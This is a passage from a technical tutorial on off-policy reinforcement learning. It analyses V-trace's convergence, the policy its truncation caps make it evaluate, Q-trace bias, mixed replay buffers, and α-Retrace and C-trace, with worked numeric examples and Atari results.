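S = E_μ[ρ_0 + γ c_0 ρ_1 + γ² c_0 c_1 ρ_2 + …].

The theorem has two assumptions. One is that ρ̄ ≥ c̄. The other is that the average of ρ_0 under μ is at least some positive number β in every state, which rules out states where μ and π have no action in common. In such a state every weight would be zero and the estimate would never move. Under these assumptions there is exactly one fixed point, and the contraction rate, in a slightly rearranged form, is

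η = 1 − (1 − γ)S ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)β < 1.

If S differs between states, the smallest S sets the rate.

The proof compares the average targets for two value functions whose difference is D. The rewards cancel when one target is subtracted from the other. What remains contains D(x_t) twice for each later state. The TD error at time t−1 adds it as the next value, and the TD error at time t subtracts it as the current value. Together they give D(x_t) the coefficient

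γ^t c_0 … c_{t−2} (ρ_{t−1} − c_{t−1} ρ_t).

The main step is to show that this coefficient has a nonnegative mean. The full ratio has a mean of 1 under μ in every state, and truncation can only lower the ratio, so the mean of ρ_t is at most 1. The bracket therefore averages at least ρ_{t−1} − c_{t−1}, which is nonnegative because ρ̄ ≥ c̄. The starting state's coefficient, 1 − ρ_0, also has a nonnegative mean. The new difference therefore can't exceed the largest old difference times the sum of the coefficients. V(x_0) contributes 1 to that sum, and each TD error adds γ times its weight and subtracts its weight, so the total is 1 − (1 − γ)S.

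This argument fails if c̄ is larger than ρ̄. With ρ̄ = 1 and c̄ = 4 in the running example, the mean of ρ is 0.4, so the bracket after an R averages 1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6. Errors of opposite sign in different states could then reinforce each other. The learner may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

V-trace can contract more slowly than one-step learning, which Retrace never does. With both caps at 1, S is 0.4 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.625 in the running example, and the contraction rate is 0.9375. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 71 expected updates, compared with 44 for the one-step target. V-trace is slower here because its small TD-error weights shrink every correction.

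A second theorem shows that, when learning from samples with one table entry per state, V-trace converges with probability 1 if the learner keeps visiting every state and its step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Chen and colleagues later gave the first bound on the error after a limited amount of data, for a version in which each round updates every state from a fresh trajectory. With well-chosen step sizes, the expected squared error after k rounds is at most proportional to 1/k, and the bound grows logarithmically with the number of states. These results don't automatically extend to critics that share parameters between states. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that V-trace can be unstable even with a linear critic.

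### What the trace cap changes

The cap c̄ affects how fast the learner converges and how noisy its targets are, but not the value function it converges to. As in Retrace, the trace weights multiplying each TD error depend only on earlier actions, so a TD error that averages zero still averages zero after weighting.

Setting ρ̄ = 4 in the running example leaves the TD-error weights untruncated, so the fixed point is 8 for every c̄. The table shows how c̄ affects the contraction rate and average target, both for unending trajectories, and the noise, which is the standard deviation of a ten-step target when V is already correct.

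| c̄ | Average trace weight | Contraction rate | Average target from V = 4 | Noise at V = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.844 | 4.625 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.783 | 4.870 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 40 |

With c̄ = 0, only the first TD error remains, so this is one-step learning. With c̄ = 4, there is no truncation, and one expected update reaches 8 from any starting point, although ten-step trajectories would only give a rate of 0.35. Tang, Kozuno and colleagues (2023), in *DoMo-AC*, describe the same two extremes for V-trace with an untruncated ρ, and explain the common choice of c̄ = 1 as a compromise between speed and variance. In this example, raising c̄ from 0 to 1 adds little noise, but it also gains little speed because the two policies are so different.

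Chen and colleagues recommend a c̄ below 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ is 0.9. Their bound on the noise doesn't depend on the trajectory's length when c̄ is below 1/γ, but the bound grows with the square of the length at 1/γ and exponentially above it. This bound covers the worst case, where every ratio reaches the cap. In the running example, μ takes R only a fifth of the time, and the noise stays bounded for any c̄ up to about 2.4.

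A small c̄ slows learning, and Chen and colleagues suggest longer trajectories to compensate. How much this helps depends on the policies. With ρ̄ = 4 and c̄ = 1, their formula for n steps gives rates of 0.9, 0.864 and 0.851 for one, two and three steps. The limit is 0.844, so steps beyond the third add almost nothing. If μ and π were the same, each further step would still multiply the rate by 0.9.

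The trace weight doesn't have to include a ratio. In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train language models with a critic whose targets use λ alone as the trace weight. They multiply each TD error by a ratio clipped from both below and above. They prove that this update also has a single fixed point, the value of a policy proportional to μ times the clipped ratio.

Their proof assumes that every trajectory ends within a fixed number of steps. Without that limit, a trace weight of 1 can make the update diverge, even with exact ratios on the TD errors. This happens in the two-state example where Q^π(λ) diverges, and at the same rate. A language model writing a response never returns to an earlier context, because each new token makes the context longer. The value of a context therefore depends only on later contexts, so an error in that value can't feed back into itself.

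### What to store with each trajectory

The actors in IMPALA send the learner states, actions and rewards, together with μ's action probabilities and the initial state of their recurrent network. The target needs only the probability of the recorded action, as with Retrace. Programs usually store the logarithm of this probability, because the probability of a complicated action can be too small for a computer to represent accurately. The learner computes the log-probability of the same action under π and calculates the ratio as exp(log π − log μ).

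Every change to π changes the ratios, so targets go out of date as training continues. IMPALA recomputes them for the latest policy. *Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects each batch of data once, for the policy at the start of a round of updates, and uses the result for several updates, which takes less computation.

If an agent has memory, the learner also needs its recurrent state. IMPALA's agents used an LSTM in the experiments on DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional game-like tasks. An LSTM is a network that carries information from one step to the next. The learner runs the recorded observations through its own copy of the network to compute V and the probabilities under π. If it started with a blank memory in the middle of an episode, it would lack information the actor had when choosing its actions, so both the values and the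 ratios would be wrong, especially in the first few steps.

The learner also needs the state after the last action, whose value completes the last TD error, and a record of where episodes end. PARL, another reinforcement learning library, sets the discount to zero at the end of an episode. This removes the next state's value from the TD error and stops the backward recursion, so rewards from the next episode do not affect the previous episode's targets. Suppose the episode in the hand calculation ended after the L, and the final R belonged to a new episode. With both caps at 1, v_1 is 4 + 0.25 × (0 − 4) = 3 and v_0 is 4.6 + 0.9 × (3 − 4) = 3.7. Without the zero discount, v_0 would be 4.6315.

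A time limit needs different treatment, because the task could have continued. The recursion must still stop, but the TD error should include the value of the state in which the time ran out. In the example, this gives v_1 = 3.9 and v_0 = 4.51. The data therefore need two flags, one for true terminations and one for any break in the sequence. They must also include the state at the break, because the next recorded state is the start of a new episode.

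## Working out which policy V-trace evaluates

The cap ρ̄ on the TD-error weight determines which policy's value V-trace learns, and at common settings that policy is neither π nor μ. To identify it, we again look for the V at which the weighted TD error averages zero in every state.

### The intermediate policy

In state x, the behaviour policy takes action a with probability μ(a|x), and V-trace multiplies the resulting TD error by min(ρ̄, π(a|x)/μ(a|x)). The product of these two factors is min(ρ̄μ(a|x), π(a|x)). The weighted TD error therefore averages zero when

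Σ_a min(ρ̄μ(a|x), π(a|x)) × [r(x, a) + γ E V(x′) − V(x)] = 0,

where E V(x′) is the average value of the state that follows. The minima are never negative, but they usually add up to less than 1. Let Z(x) be their sum. Dividing the equation by Z(x) turns the minima into the probabilities of a policy:

π_ρ̄(a|x) = min(ρ̄μ(a|x), π(a|x)) / Z(x).

The equation now requires V(x) to equal the reward plus the discounted next value, averaged over the actions of π_ρ̄. This is the Bellman equation of π_ρ̄, and its only solution is the value of that policy. Espeholt and colleagues prove the result this way for infinitely long trajectories, and Chen and colleagues show that the fixed point is the same for trajectories of any fixed length. Honari and colleagues base part of their analysis on this theorem.

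The argument works for any non-negative weight that multiplies the whole TD error. The learner estimates the value of the policy proportional to μ times the weight. A weight of 1 gives μ, the full importance ratio gives π, and the truncated ratio gives π_ρ̄.

In the running example with ρ̄ = 1, the minimum is 0.2 for L, where π is smaller, and 0.2 for R, where μ is smaller. The two minimums are equal, so V-trace evaluates a policy that picks each action half the time, which has a value of 5. The table gives the results for other caps.

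| ρ̄ | Minimum for L and R | Z | π_ρ̄ for L and R | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 8 |

Between caps of 0.25 and 4, the fixed point is 10ρ̄/(1 + ρ̄). Equal increases in ρ̄ therefore raise it by less and less.

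Z is the average TD-error weight in the state. Because it multiplies every term of the equation, it affects how fast the estimate moves but not the value it converges to. Z is needed to compute the importance ratio for π_ρ̄ itself, which is the truncated ratio divided by Z. In the example with ρ̄ = 1, the truncated ratios are 0.25 for L and 1 for R, and dividing by Z = 0.4 gives π_ρ̄/μ values of 0.625 and 2.5. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses π_ρ̄/μ when it adds a further correction to V-trace, so that the correction and V-trace refer to the same policy.

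Sampling from π_ρ̄ doesn't require Z. A program can draw an action from π, keep it with probability min(1, ρ̄μ/π), and draw again if it rejects the action. With ρ̄ = 1 in the example, the program draws R 80 percent of the time but keeps only a quarter of those draws. It keeps every L, so it returns R and L equally often. The cap reduces the probability of actions that π takes much more often than μ did, and the probabilities that remain are scaled up to sum to 1.

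Since the formula includes μ, V-trace can give the same target policy different values from different data. If μ took R 60 percent of the time instead of 20, V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 would give 7.5 instead of 5, although π would still be worth 8.

### When the answer is exactly π or exactly μ

If ρ̄ is at least as large as every ratio π/μ, each minimum equals π(a|x) and V-trace evaluates π exactly. If ρ̄ is no larger than the smallest ratio, each minimum equals ρ̄μ(a|x). The factor ρ̄ then cancels, and V-trace evaluates μ exactly. In the running example, the largest ratio is 4 and the smallest is 0.25, so the last row of the table shows the first case and the first row shows the second.

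*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) uses V-trace to train a critic for a fixed target policy while the behaviour policy drifts away from it. According to that paper, ρ̄ must be infinite to remove the bias. If the ratios are bounded, setting ρ̄ to the largest ratio is enough, because that cap truncates nothing. But Chen and colleagues note that the largest ratio can be infinite when there are infinitely many states or actions. For example, the ratio between two Gaussian policies with the same spread and different means grows without limit in one direction, so every finite ρ̄ truncates some ratios.

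If π never takes some action that μ does take, the smallest ratio π/μ is 0, so no positive ρ̄ is small enough to make V-trace evaluate μ. Espeholt and colleagues say that the limit as ρ̄ approaches zero is the value of μ, but in this case it is the value of μ restricted to the actions that π might take, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

If the target policy is deterministic, only one action in each state has a minimum above zero, and dividing by Z gives that action probability 1. V-trace then evaluates π exactly for every positive ρ̄. If π always took R in the running example, the fixed point would be 10 even with ρ̄ = 0.25, but learning would be slower because the average weight would be only 0.05. But if μ never takes an action that π might take, that action has zero probability under π_ρ̄ for every ρ̄.

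The comparison with ρ̄ applies to each state separately, but bias in one state's value also affects the values of states that lead to it. Suppose that a new state always leads to the running example's state, whatever the agent does, and that π and μ behave identically in the new state. The cap has no effect in the new state, but with ρ̄ = 1 that state's value is still too low by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, because its target includes the biased value of the next state.

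### Why the cap moves V-trace but not Retrace

At V^π, the average TD error after action a is Q^π(x, a) − V^π(x), which is known as the advantage of the action. V-trace leaves V^π in place only if the advantages cancel under its own weights, so that

Σ_a min(ρ̄μ(a|x), π(a|x)) × (Q^π(x, a) − V^π(x)) = 0

in every state. A state meets this condition if π_ρ̄ equals π there, or if all the actions that π might take there are equally good. Otherwise the advantages cancel only by coincidence. In the running example they are −0.8 for L and 0.2 for R, and a cap of 1 gives R too little weight to balance L.

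Retrace needs no such balance, because at Q^π its average TD error is zero after each action separately.

It would be wrong to conclude that a critic for Q makes truncation safe everywhere. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* writes Retrace with a full importance ratio inside the TD error:

r_t + γ w_{t+1} Q(x_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(x_t, a_t).

This ratio turns an average over μ's next actions into an average over π's. Capping it at ρ̄ gives Q-trace, and the fixed point moves. The limit then satisfies

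Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ E[Σ_b min(ρ̄μ(b|x′), π(b|x′)) Q(x′, b)],

where E averages over the next state x′. The sum equals Z(x′) times the average of Q over π_ρ̄. V-trace's weight multiplies all three terms of the TD error, so Z cancels. Q-trace's weight multiplies only the next value, so Z remains and acts as an extra discount. Its limit is the action value of π_ρ̄ in an altered problem, where the agent loses a fraction 1 − Z(x′) of its future reward on entering each state.

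With ρ̄ = 1 in the running example, the effective discount falls from 0.9 to 0.36. Q-trace settles at 0.28 for L and 1.28 for R. These are lower than the values under π (7.2 and 8.2) and even those under μ, the worse policy (1.8 and 2.8).

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* points out that Q-trace's limit need not be the Q-function of any policy. Adding 1 to both rewards gives an example. Every policy now earns at least 1 per step, so every action value is at least 10. V-trace's fixed point rises from 5 to 15, the new value of the half-and-half policy. Q-trace's values rise only to 1.84 and 2.84, too low for any policy. Q-trace's limit, like V-trace's, depends on ρ̄ and not on c̄.

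Both papers bound the distance between this limit and Q^π for rewards between 0 and 1. The later bound, from the paper on generalized Bellman operators, simplifies for Q-trace to

γ(1 − Z) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γZ))

if Z is the same in every state. In the running example it gives 8.44, against an actual error of 6.92, and it is exact when every reward is 1. The earlier bound divides the largest value of π(a|x) − ρ̄μ(a|x) for any single action by (1 − γ)², and it can fail when there are many actions. Suppose that π spreads its choices evenly over 100 actions to which μ gives almost no probability, every reward is 1, and γ is 0.9. The formula allows an error of at most 1. The true values are 10 and Q-trace's are barely above 1, so the actual error is about 9. The later bound adds up the shortfalls of all the actions and so avoids this problem.

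### What "between" means

Espeholt and colleagues describe π_ρ̄ as somewhere between μ and π. The description is exact for the relative probabilities of two actions. If a and b are actions that both policies take,

π_ρ̄(a)/π_ρ̄(b) = μ(a)/μ(b) × min(ρ̄, w_a)/min(ρ̄, w_b),

where w_a and w_b are their importance ratios. Capping two numbers can bring their quotient closer to 1 but can't push it past 1 or further away. The relative probability therefore lies between its value under μ and its value under π. With only two actions, this fixes the whole policy, and each probability also lies between those of μ and π.

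With three actions, a single probability can fall outside that range. Take a one-step problem with

μ = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and π = (0.2, 0.1, 0.7),

where only the first action pays, with a reward of 1. Both policies are worth 0.2. With ρ̄ = 1 the minima are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, so

π_ρ̄ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

V-trace converges to 0.5, two and a half times the value of either policy. The second action has a small minimum because π seldom takes it, and the third because μ seldom took it. The first action has the largest minimum because it is the only one the two policies agree on, and scaling up the minima to sum to 1 raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5. If the first action's reward were -1 instead of 1, V-trace would underestimate the value by the same amount.

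Continuous policies show the same concentration. Let μ and π be Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 1. With ρ̄ = 1, π_ρ̄ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.82, so V-trace evaluates a policy that is less random than either μ or π. If the best actions lie halfway between the two means, the critic's value estimates will be too high.

Even with two actions, the value of π_ρ̄ can also fall outside the range between the values of μ and π if there is more than one decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 only by choosing R twice in a row, without discounting. At the first decision, μ picks R with probability 0.2 and π with probability 0.8. At the second, these probabilities are swapped. μ and π each succeed 16 percent of the time. With ρ̄ = 1, π_ρ̄ picks R half the time at both decisions and succeeds 25 percent of the time.

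These cases also qualify a remark by Espeholt and colleagues that a larger ρ̄ means a smaller bias. Raising ρ̄ never increases the summed difference between the probabilities of π_ρ̄ and π, but it can move the value of π_ρ̄ further from that of π. In the three-action problem, a cap of 1/7 makes V-trace evaluate μ, which happens to have the same value as π, 0.2. Raising the cap to 1 reduces the summed difference from 1.2 to 0.9 but increases the value to 0.5. The value then falls back to 0.2 as the cap rises to 7.

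### Nearly opposite policies

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) gives an example in which π_ρ̄ lies between μ and π but is still a poor stand-in for π. One policy almost always turns left and the other almost always turns right. Suppose μ goes left with probability φ and right with probability 1 − φ, and π does the reverse. With ρ̄ = 1, min(μ(a), π(a)) is the smaller of φ and 1 − φ for both actions, so V-trace evaluates the uniform policy whatever φ is. The running example is the case φ = 0.8, with L as left.

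Making the policies more extreme does not change the intermediate policy, but it increases the error. If μ takes R 1 percent of the time and π takes it 99 percent of the time, V^μ is 0.1, V^π is 9.9, and V-trace still settles at 5. It also converges very slowly, because the average weight is 0.02. With c̄ = 1 and unending trajectories, it takes about 2,260 expected updates to reduce the distance to the fixed point by a factor of 100, compared with 71 in the running example.

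Schmitt and colleagues stress that this is a bias, not a shortage of data. V-trace with this cap would give the wrong answer even with infinite data. Ordinary importance sampling could estimate the value of π from μ's trajectories, although it would need an enormous number of them.

### How large the gap can be

For rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues prove that in every state

|V^{π_ρ̄} − V^π| ≤ 2d / (1 − γ)²,

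where d is the largest value over all states of Σ_a |π_ρ̄(a|x) − π(a|x)|. The bound confirms that the gap vanishes as π_ρ̄ approaches π, but it is very loose. In the running example with ρ̄ = 1, d is 0.6 and the bound is 120. The actual gap is 3, and no two policies could differ by more than 10. The bound only excludes anything when d is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for a discount of 0.9 and 0.005 for 0.99.

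An exact expression is more informative. Along any trajectory, the discounted TD errors computed with V^π add up to the return minus V^π at the starting state. Averaging over trajectories that follow π_ρ̄ gives

V^{π_ρ̄}(x) − V^π(x) = E_{π_ρ̄}[Σ_t γ^t Σ_a π_ρ̄(a|x_t) (Q^π(x_t, a) − V^π(x_t))].

The gap is the expected discounted sum of advantages under π_ρ̄. In the running example, the expected advantage per step is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.3, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the gap is −0.3/(1 − 0.9) = −3.

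This gives a tighter bound. Let s be the largest difference between the Q^π values of two actions in the same state. The average advantage in any state is at most ds/2 in size, so the gap is at most ds/(2(1 − γ)). In the running example s is 1, and the bound is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which equals the actual gap. If most single actions barely affect the return, V-trace can therefore be accurate even when its intermediate policy is far from π.

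A learner can also use its own data to bound d. The summed difference between π_ρ̄ and π in a state is at most 2(1 − Z), where Z is the average TD-error weight in that state. When ρ̄ is 1, Z equals 1 minus half the summed difference between μ and π. If the average weight in a state is 0.99, the summed difference between π_ρ̄ and π is therefore at most 0.02. A low average weight does not necessarily mean there is bias, since the deterministic target policies above have low weights and no bias.

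### Data from many behaviour policies

The derivation so far assumes a single behaviour policy μ, but a replay buffer holds data from many versions of the policy. Schmitt and colleagues also have several agents share one buffer, so a sample may come from any agent at any point in its training. They model the data as coming from a family of behaviour policies μ_z, where the random variable z identifies the policy that produced the sample.

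One-step targets still lead to a single policy. Let p(z|x) be the share of the data in state x that came from μ_z, and suppose that the learner calculates each ratio with the probability stored for that sample. The condition for a zero average now contains the average of the minima over z, so the fixed point is the value of the policy proportional to

Σ_z p(z|x) min(ρ̄μ_z(a|x), π(a|x)).

Suppose that half the data in the running example came from μ and half from π itself, and that ρ̄ is 1. The minima for L and R are 0.2 and 0.2 in μ's half, and 0.2 and 0.8 in π's half. Their averages are 0.2 and 0.5, so the implied policy takes R with probability 5/7 and is worth 7.14. This is above 6.5, the midpoint of the fixed points for each half alone (5 and 8), because data close to the target policy count for more: the average weight is 1 for data from π and only 0.4 for data from μ.

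The formula takes the minimum before the average, and this order affects the result. If the second half of the data came from a policy that takes R 90 percent of the time, the formula would give 7.69, whereas averaging the two behaviour policies first and treating the result as a single μ would give 7.33. The shares p(z|x) can also differ between states, so a state that only old policies visited gets the intermediate policy of those old policies, however much fresh data the buffer holds for other states.

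With longer traces, this formula no longer holds for a mixed buffer. With a single μ, the trace weights can't move the fixed point because, given the state, earlier actions don't help predict the next TD error. In a mixed buffer they do, because they are evidence of which policy was acting. At the one-step fixed point, the average error is positive for some behaviour policies and negative for others, and it cancels only across the whole mixture. Traces last longer on data from policies that resemble π, so later errors from those policies get more weight and the errors no longer cancel.

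The running example makes this concrete. On an unending trajectory from μ_z, every weighted TD error has the same mean, g_z. If C_z is the average trace weight on that data, each step further ahead multiplies the contribution by another γC_z. The trajectory therefore contributes

g_z(1 + γC_z + γ²C_z² + …) = g_z / (1 − γC_z).

With c̄ = 1, C_z is 0.4 for data from μ and 1 for data from π, so the multipliers are 1.56 and 10. Data from π now supply 94 percent of the total weight, compared with 71 percent for one-step targets, and the fixed point moves towards 8. The table shows the result for three trace caps, all with ρ̄ = 1 and the same half-and-half buffer.

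| c̄ | Share of weight from π's data | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 7.14 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 7.31 |
| 1 | 94% | 7.82 |

The length of the trajectories matters for the same reason. With c̄ = 1, the fixed point is 7.14 for one-step targets and 7.33 for two-step targets. The expected update still has exactly one fixed point, because an average of contractions is a contraction. But the claim that c̄ affects only speed and noise holds only when all the data come from one behaviour policy. Learners without a replay buffer can also mix behaviour policies. In IMPALA, each trajectory comes from one version of the policy, but a batch combines trajectories from many actors, which may have copied different versions. The effect should be small if those versions are similar.

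The dependence on c̄ disappears if ρ̄ is at least as large as every ratio in the buffer. The weighted TD error at V^π then averages to zero for each behaviour policy separately, so it also averages to zero however the policies are weighted. Schmitt and colleagues similarly prove that with untruncated importance sampling, the expected return is V^π for every z, and therefore for the mixture. Retrace also keeps its fixed point in a mixed buffer, since at Q^π the average TD error is zero after every action, whichever policy chose it.

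## Choosing the truncation levels

Raising ρ̄ can bring the value V-trace learns closer to the value of π, but it makes each target noisier. Raising c̄ speeds up learning, but the noise can then compound from step to step. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, Dabney and Munos, 2020) treats these choices as a single trade-off among the variance of the target, the contraction rate and the fixed-point bias. Its framework also covers methods without truncation levels, including uncorrected n-step returns, which several successful agents use.

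### The three-way trade

Let T̂Q be the target computed from one sample of data, T̃Q its average, Q̃ the fixed point and Γ the contraction rate. Rowland and colleagues prove that

E‖T̂Q − Q^π‖_∞ ≤ √(E‖T̂Q − T̃Q‖₂²) + Γ‖Q − Q̃‖_∞ + ‖Q̃ − Q^π‖₂.

Here ‖·‖_∞ is the largest error over all state-action pairs, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The proof splits the difference between the sampled target and Q^π into three terms: the difference between the sample and its average, between the average and the fixed point, and between the fixed point and Q^π. Averaging more data shrinks the first term and repeating the update shrinks the second, but neither reduces the third.

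A second theorem shows that no update can make all three small on every problem when its data are limited. Take a family of problems that differ only in their rewards, which can be anything between −R_max and R_max. Suppose the data miss some set of state-action pairs with probability p, and that these pairs make up a share D of π's discounted visits from some starting pair. Then for some choice of rewards,

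√variance + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) Γ + bias ≥ p D R_max/(1 − γ).

The proof uses two problems. The reward for every pair in the missed set is R_max in one problem and −R_max in the other, and all other rewards are 0 in both. With probability p the data look the same in both problems, so the learner must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

In the running example, three actions drawn from μ include no R with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and R makes up 82 percent of π's discounted visits if the first action is R. For some rewards between −1 and 1, the sum is therefore at least 0.512 × 0.82 × 10, or about 4.2. This is a weak constraint, since a contraction rate of 0.729 alone contributes 14.6 to the left-hand side. The bound also approaches zero as the data come to cover the actions π takes. The theorem rules out a perfect method but doesn't help in deciding which of the three to sacrifice.

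The table compares the main options, using three-step targets in the running example. The fixed point is given as the state's value, which for the action-value methods is the average of Q over π. Noise is the standard deviation of the target when every current estimate is 4. For V-trace it includes variation from the first action, which the other methods take as given.

| Target | Contraction rate | Fixed point | Noise |
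|---|---|---|---|
| Full importance sampling (Q) | 0.729 | 8 | 2.01 |
| Retrace, λ = 1 | 0.851 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Uncorrected return (Q) | 0.729 | 4.21 | 0.48 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 4, c̄ = 1 | 0.851 | 8 | 1.27 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 2, c̄ = 1 | 0.911 | 6.67 | 0.64 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 1, c̄ = 1 | 0.940 | 5 | 0.33 |

Full importance sampling is fast and unbiased but noisy. Retrace is somewhat slower, while the uncorrected return is as fast as full importance sampling but less accurate. V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 is both slow and biased here, and its only advantage is low noise.

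### What uncorrected returns estimate

An uncorrected n-step target for an action value adds up n recorded rewards and then bootstraps with the average of Q under π:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ E_πQ(x_{t+n}, ·).

After the given first action, the next n − 1 actions come from μ and the one after that from π. Rowland and colleagues show that the fixed point is the value of a policy that keeps alternating between one action from π and n − 1 from μ. If the learner bootstrapped from a state value V instead, no action would come from π and it would learn V^μ.

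In the running example, the three-step version satisfies

V = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.729V,

so V is 4.21, where the truth is 8. For n steps the answer is 2 + 0.6/(1 − 0.9ⁿ). It falls to 5.16 with two steps and 2.92 with ten, so most of the damage comes from the first few extra steps.

Two strong Atari agents use uncorrected returns despite numbers like these. Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, and R2D2 is a distributed agent with a recurrent network. The reason is easier to see when μ and π are closer. Suppose μ takes R 70 percent of the time instead of 20, and the learner starts from Q = 0 with ten-step targets. The table shows the average of Q under π after each expected update.

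| Updates | Uncorrected | Retrace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.66 | 3.62 |
| 2 | 6.28 | 5.64 |
| 3 | 6.85 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 7.05 | 7.32 |
| Limit | 7.15 | 8 |

The uncorrected learner is ahead for the first three updates and behind after that. If training stops early, or if π changes before the learner gets close to its fixed point, the biased target can be better.

### α-Retrace: biased on purpose

Retrace slows down because it cuts traces wherever π and μ disagree. Rowland and colleagues propose to reduce the disagreement by changing the question. Their α-Retrace runs ordinary Retrace, but for the target policy απ + (1 − α)μ, with α between 0 and 1. Its trace weight is

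min(1, (απ + (1 − α)μ)/μ) = (1 − α) + α min(1, π/μ).

Setting α = 1 gives Retrace, and setting α = 0 evaluates μ without cutting any traces. Between these values, lowering α never worsens the contraction rate, and strictly improves it if π and μ differ in some state that μ visits.

In the running example the average trace weight is 1 − 0.6α and the mixed policy is worth 2 + 6α. With unending trajectories the results are:

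| α | Policy's value | Contraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.844 |
| 0.75 | 6.5 | 0.802 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.730 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.574 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

With both caps at 1, V-trace also converges to 5, as α-Retrace does in the middle row, but it takes about 71 expected updates to reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size, while α-Retrace takes 15. For the same bias, α-Retrace is faster than V-trace but noisier, and it requires a critic for Q.

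α-Retrace also compares well with uncorrected returns. Choose α so that the contraction rate is 0.729, the rate of the three-step uncorrected target. The action values of α-Retrace are then too low by 2.71, and those of the uncorrected target by 3.79. Rowland and colleagues found the same pattern in a randomly generated problem with five states and three actions. For every contraction rate that an uncorrected return reached, some α reached it with less bias. They repeated the comparison in larger random problems and in a chain of states, with several pairs of policies. Mixing μ into the target policy of Tree-backup did not work nearly as well. It added bias and barely improved the contraction rate, because Tree-backup's weights stay small even when the policies agree.

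Some bias is harmless if the learner only needs to know which action is best. Rowland and colleagues prove that if each state has a single best action under Q^π, some α below 1 leaves every best action unchanged. Q changes continuously with the policy, so a small enough policy change can't close the gap in value between the best action and the next. How small the change must be depends on the smallest gap in any state, which a learner seldom knows.

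### C-trace: choosing the speed instead of α

C-trace, from the same paper, adjusts α during training to reach a contraction rate chosen in advance. For each trajectory it calculates

Ĉ = 1 − (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Π_{s=1}^{t} ((1 − α) + α min(1, w_s)),

where w_s is the importance ratio at step s. The average of Ĉ is the contraction rate, averaged over the state-action pairs in the training data. The method writes α as a sigmoid function of an unrestricted number φ, which keeps α between 0 and 1, and updates φ by

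φ ← φ − ε(Ĉ − Γ),

where ε is a step size and Γ is now the desired rate. If learning is slower than desired, Ĉ exceeds Γ, so α falls and the target policy moves towards μ. If Retrace is already faster than desired, α rises towards 1 and the method becomes plain Retrace. A sequence of N steps can't achieve a rate below γ^N, so with short sequences C-trace aims for γ^N whenever that is larger than Γ.

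Rowland and colleagues prove that α converges to the value that gives the desired rate, provided Retrace alone is no faster than that rate, and that Q converges to the value of the corresponding mixture policy. The procedure does not limit the bias. In the running example, setting the desired rate to that of a ten-step return, 0.9¹⁰ or 0.349, lowers α to about 0.10. The learner then evaluates a policy worth 2.6 instead of the target policy, which is worth 8. Requiring fast convergence is therefore safe only when the behaviour and target policies are fairly close.

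Anyone implementing the method should check which policy α multiplies, because the paper defines it both ways. The appendix on the large experiments defines the target policy as (1 − α)π + αμ, the reverse of the main text, but its formula for Ĉ keeps the main text's convention. Code that copied both would compute Ĉ for one mixture while learning the value of another.

### Evidence from a chain and from Atari

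The clearest experiment uses a chain of 20 states in which each step to the right gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 50. The target policy was optimal, and the behaviour policy moved left or right at random. Rowland and colleagues ran each method 200 times and measured the error in Q as data accumulated. With little data, long uncorrected returns and methods with α near 0 had the smallest errors. As the data grew, the best α rose from near 0 to near 1. Returns with full importance weights were mostly too noisy to reach a reasonable error at any point. When the learner also improved its policy after every 100 steps of experience, the biased methods again did better early on, but the less biased ones eventually overtook them.

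The targets were tested on 57 Atari games in two agents. The first was Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation, with sequences of 16 steps and three runs per game. All the multi-step targets did much better than the one-step baseline. C-trace, with its desired contraction rate set to that of a ten-step return, learned about as fast as the uncorrected return and finished with higher scores. The second agent was R2D2, with 256 actors, sequences of 80 steps and two runs per game. C-trace matched or beat both R2D2's original uncorrected return and Retrace on mean and median scores. In games where Retrace contracted more slowly than desired, C-trace reached the desired rate by lowering α, and in the others it behaved like Retrace.

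The Atari results are encouraging but not decisive, because each game had only two or three runs, and for Double DQN the researchers chose the uncorrected return's length from only two candidates, three and five steps, using four games. C-trace seemed easy to set, because with Double DQN, targets equivalent to five, seven and ten steps gave similar results. The gap between Retrace and the uncorrected return was smaller in Double DQN than in R2D2. Rowland and colleagues suggest that R2D2's many actors keep its data closer to the current policy, so a correction is less necessary.

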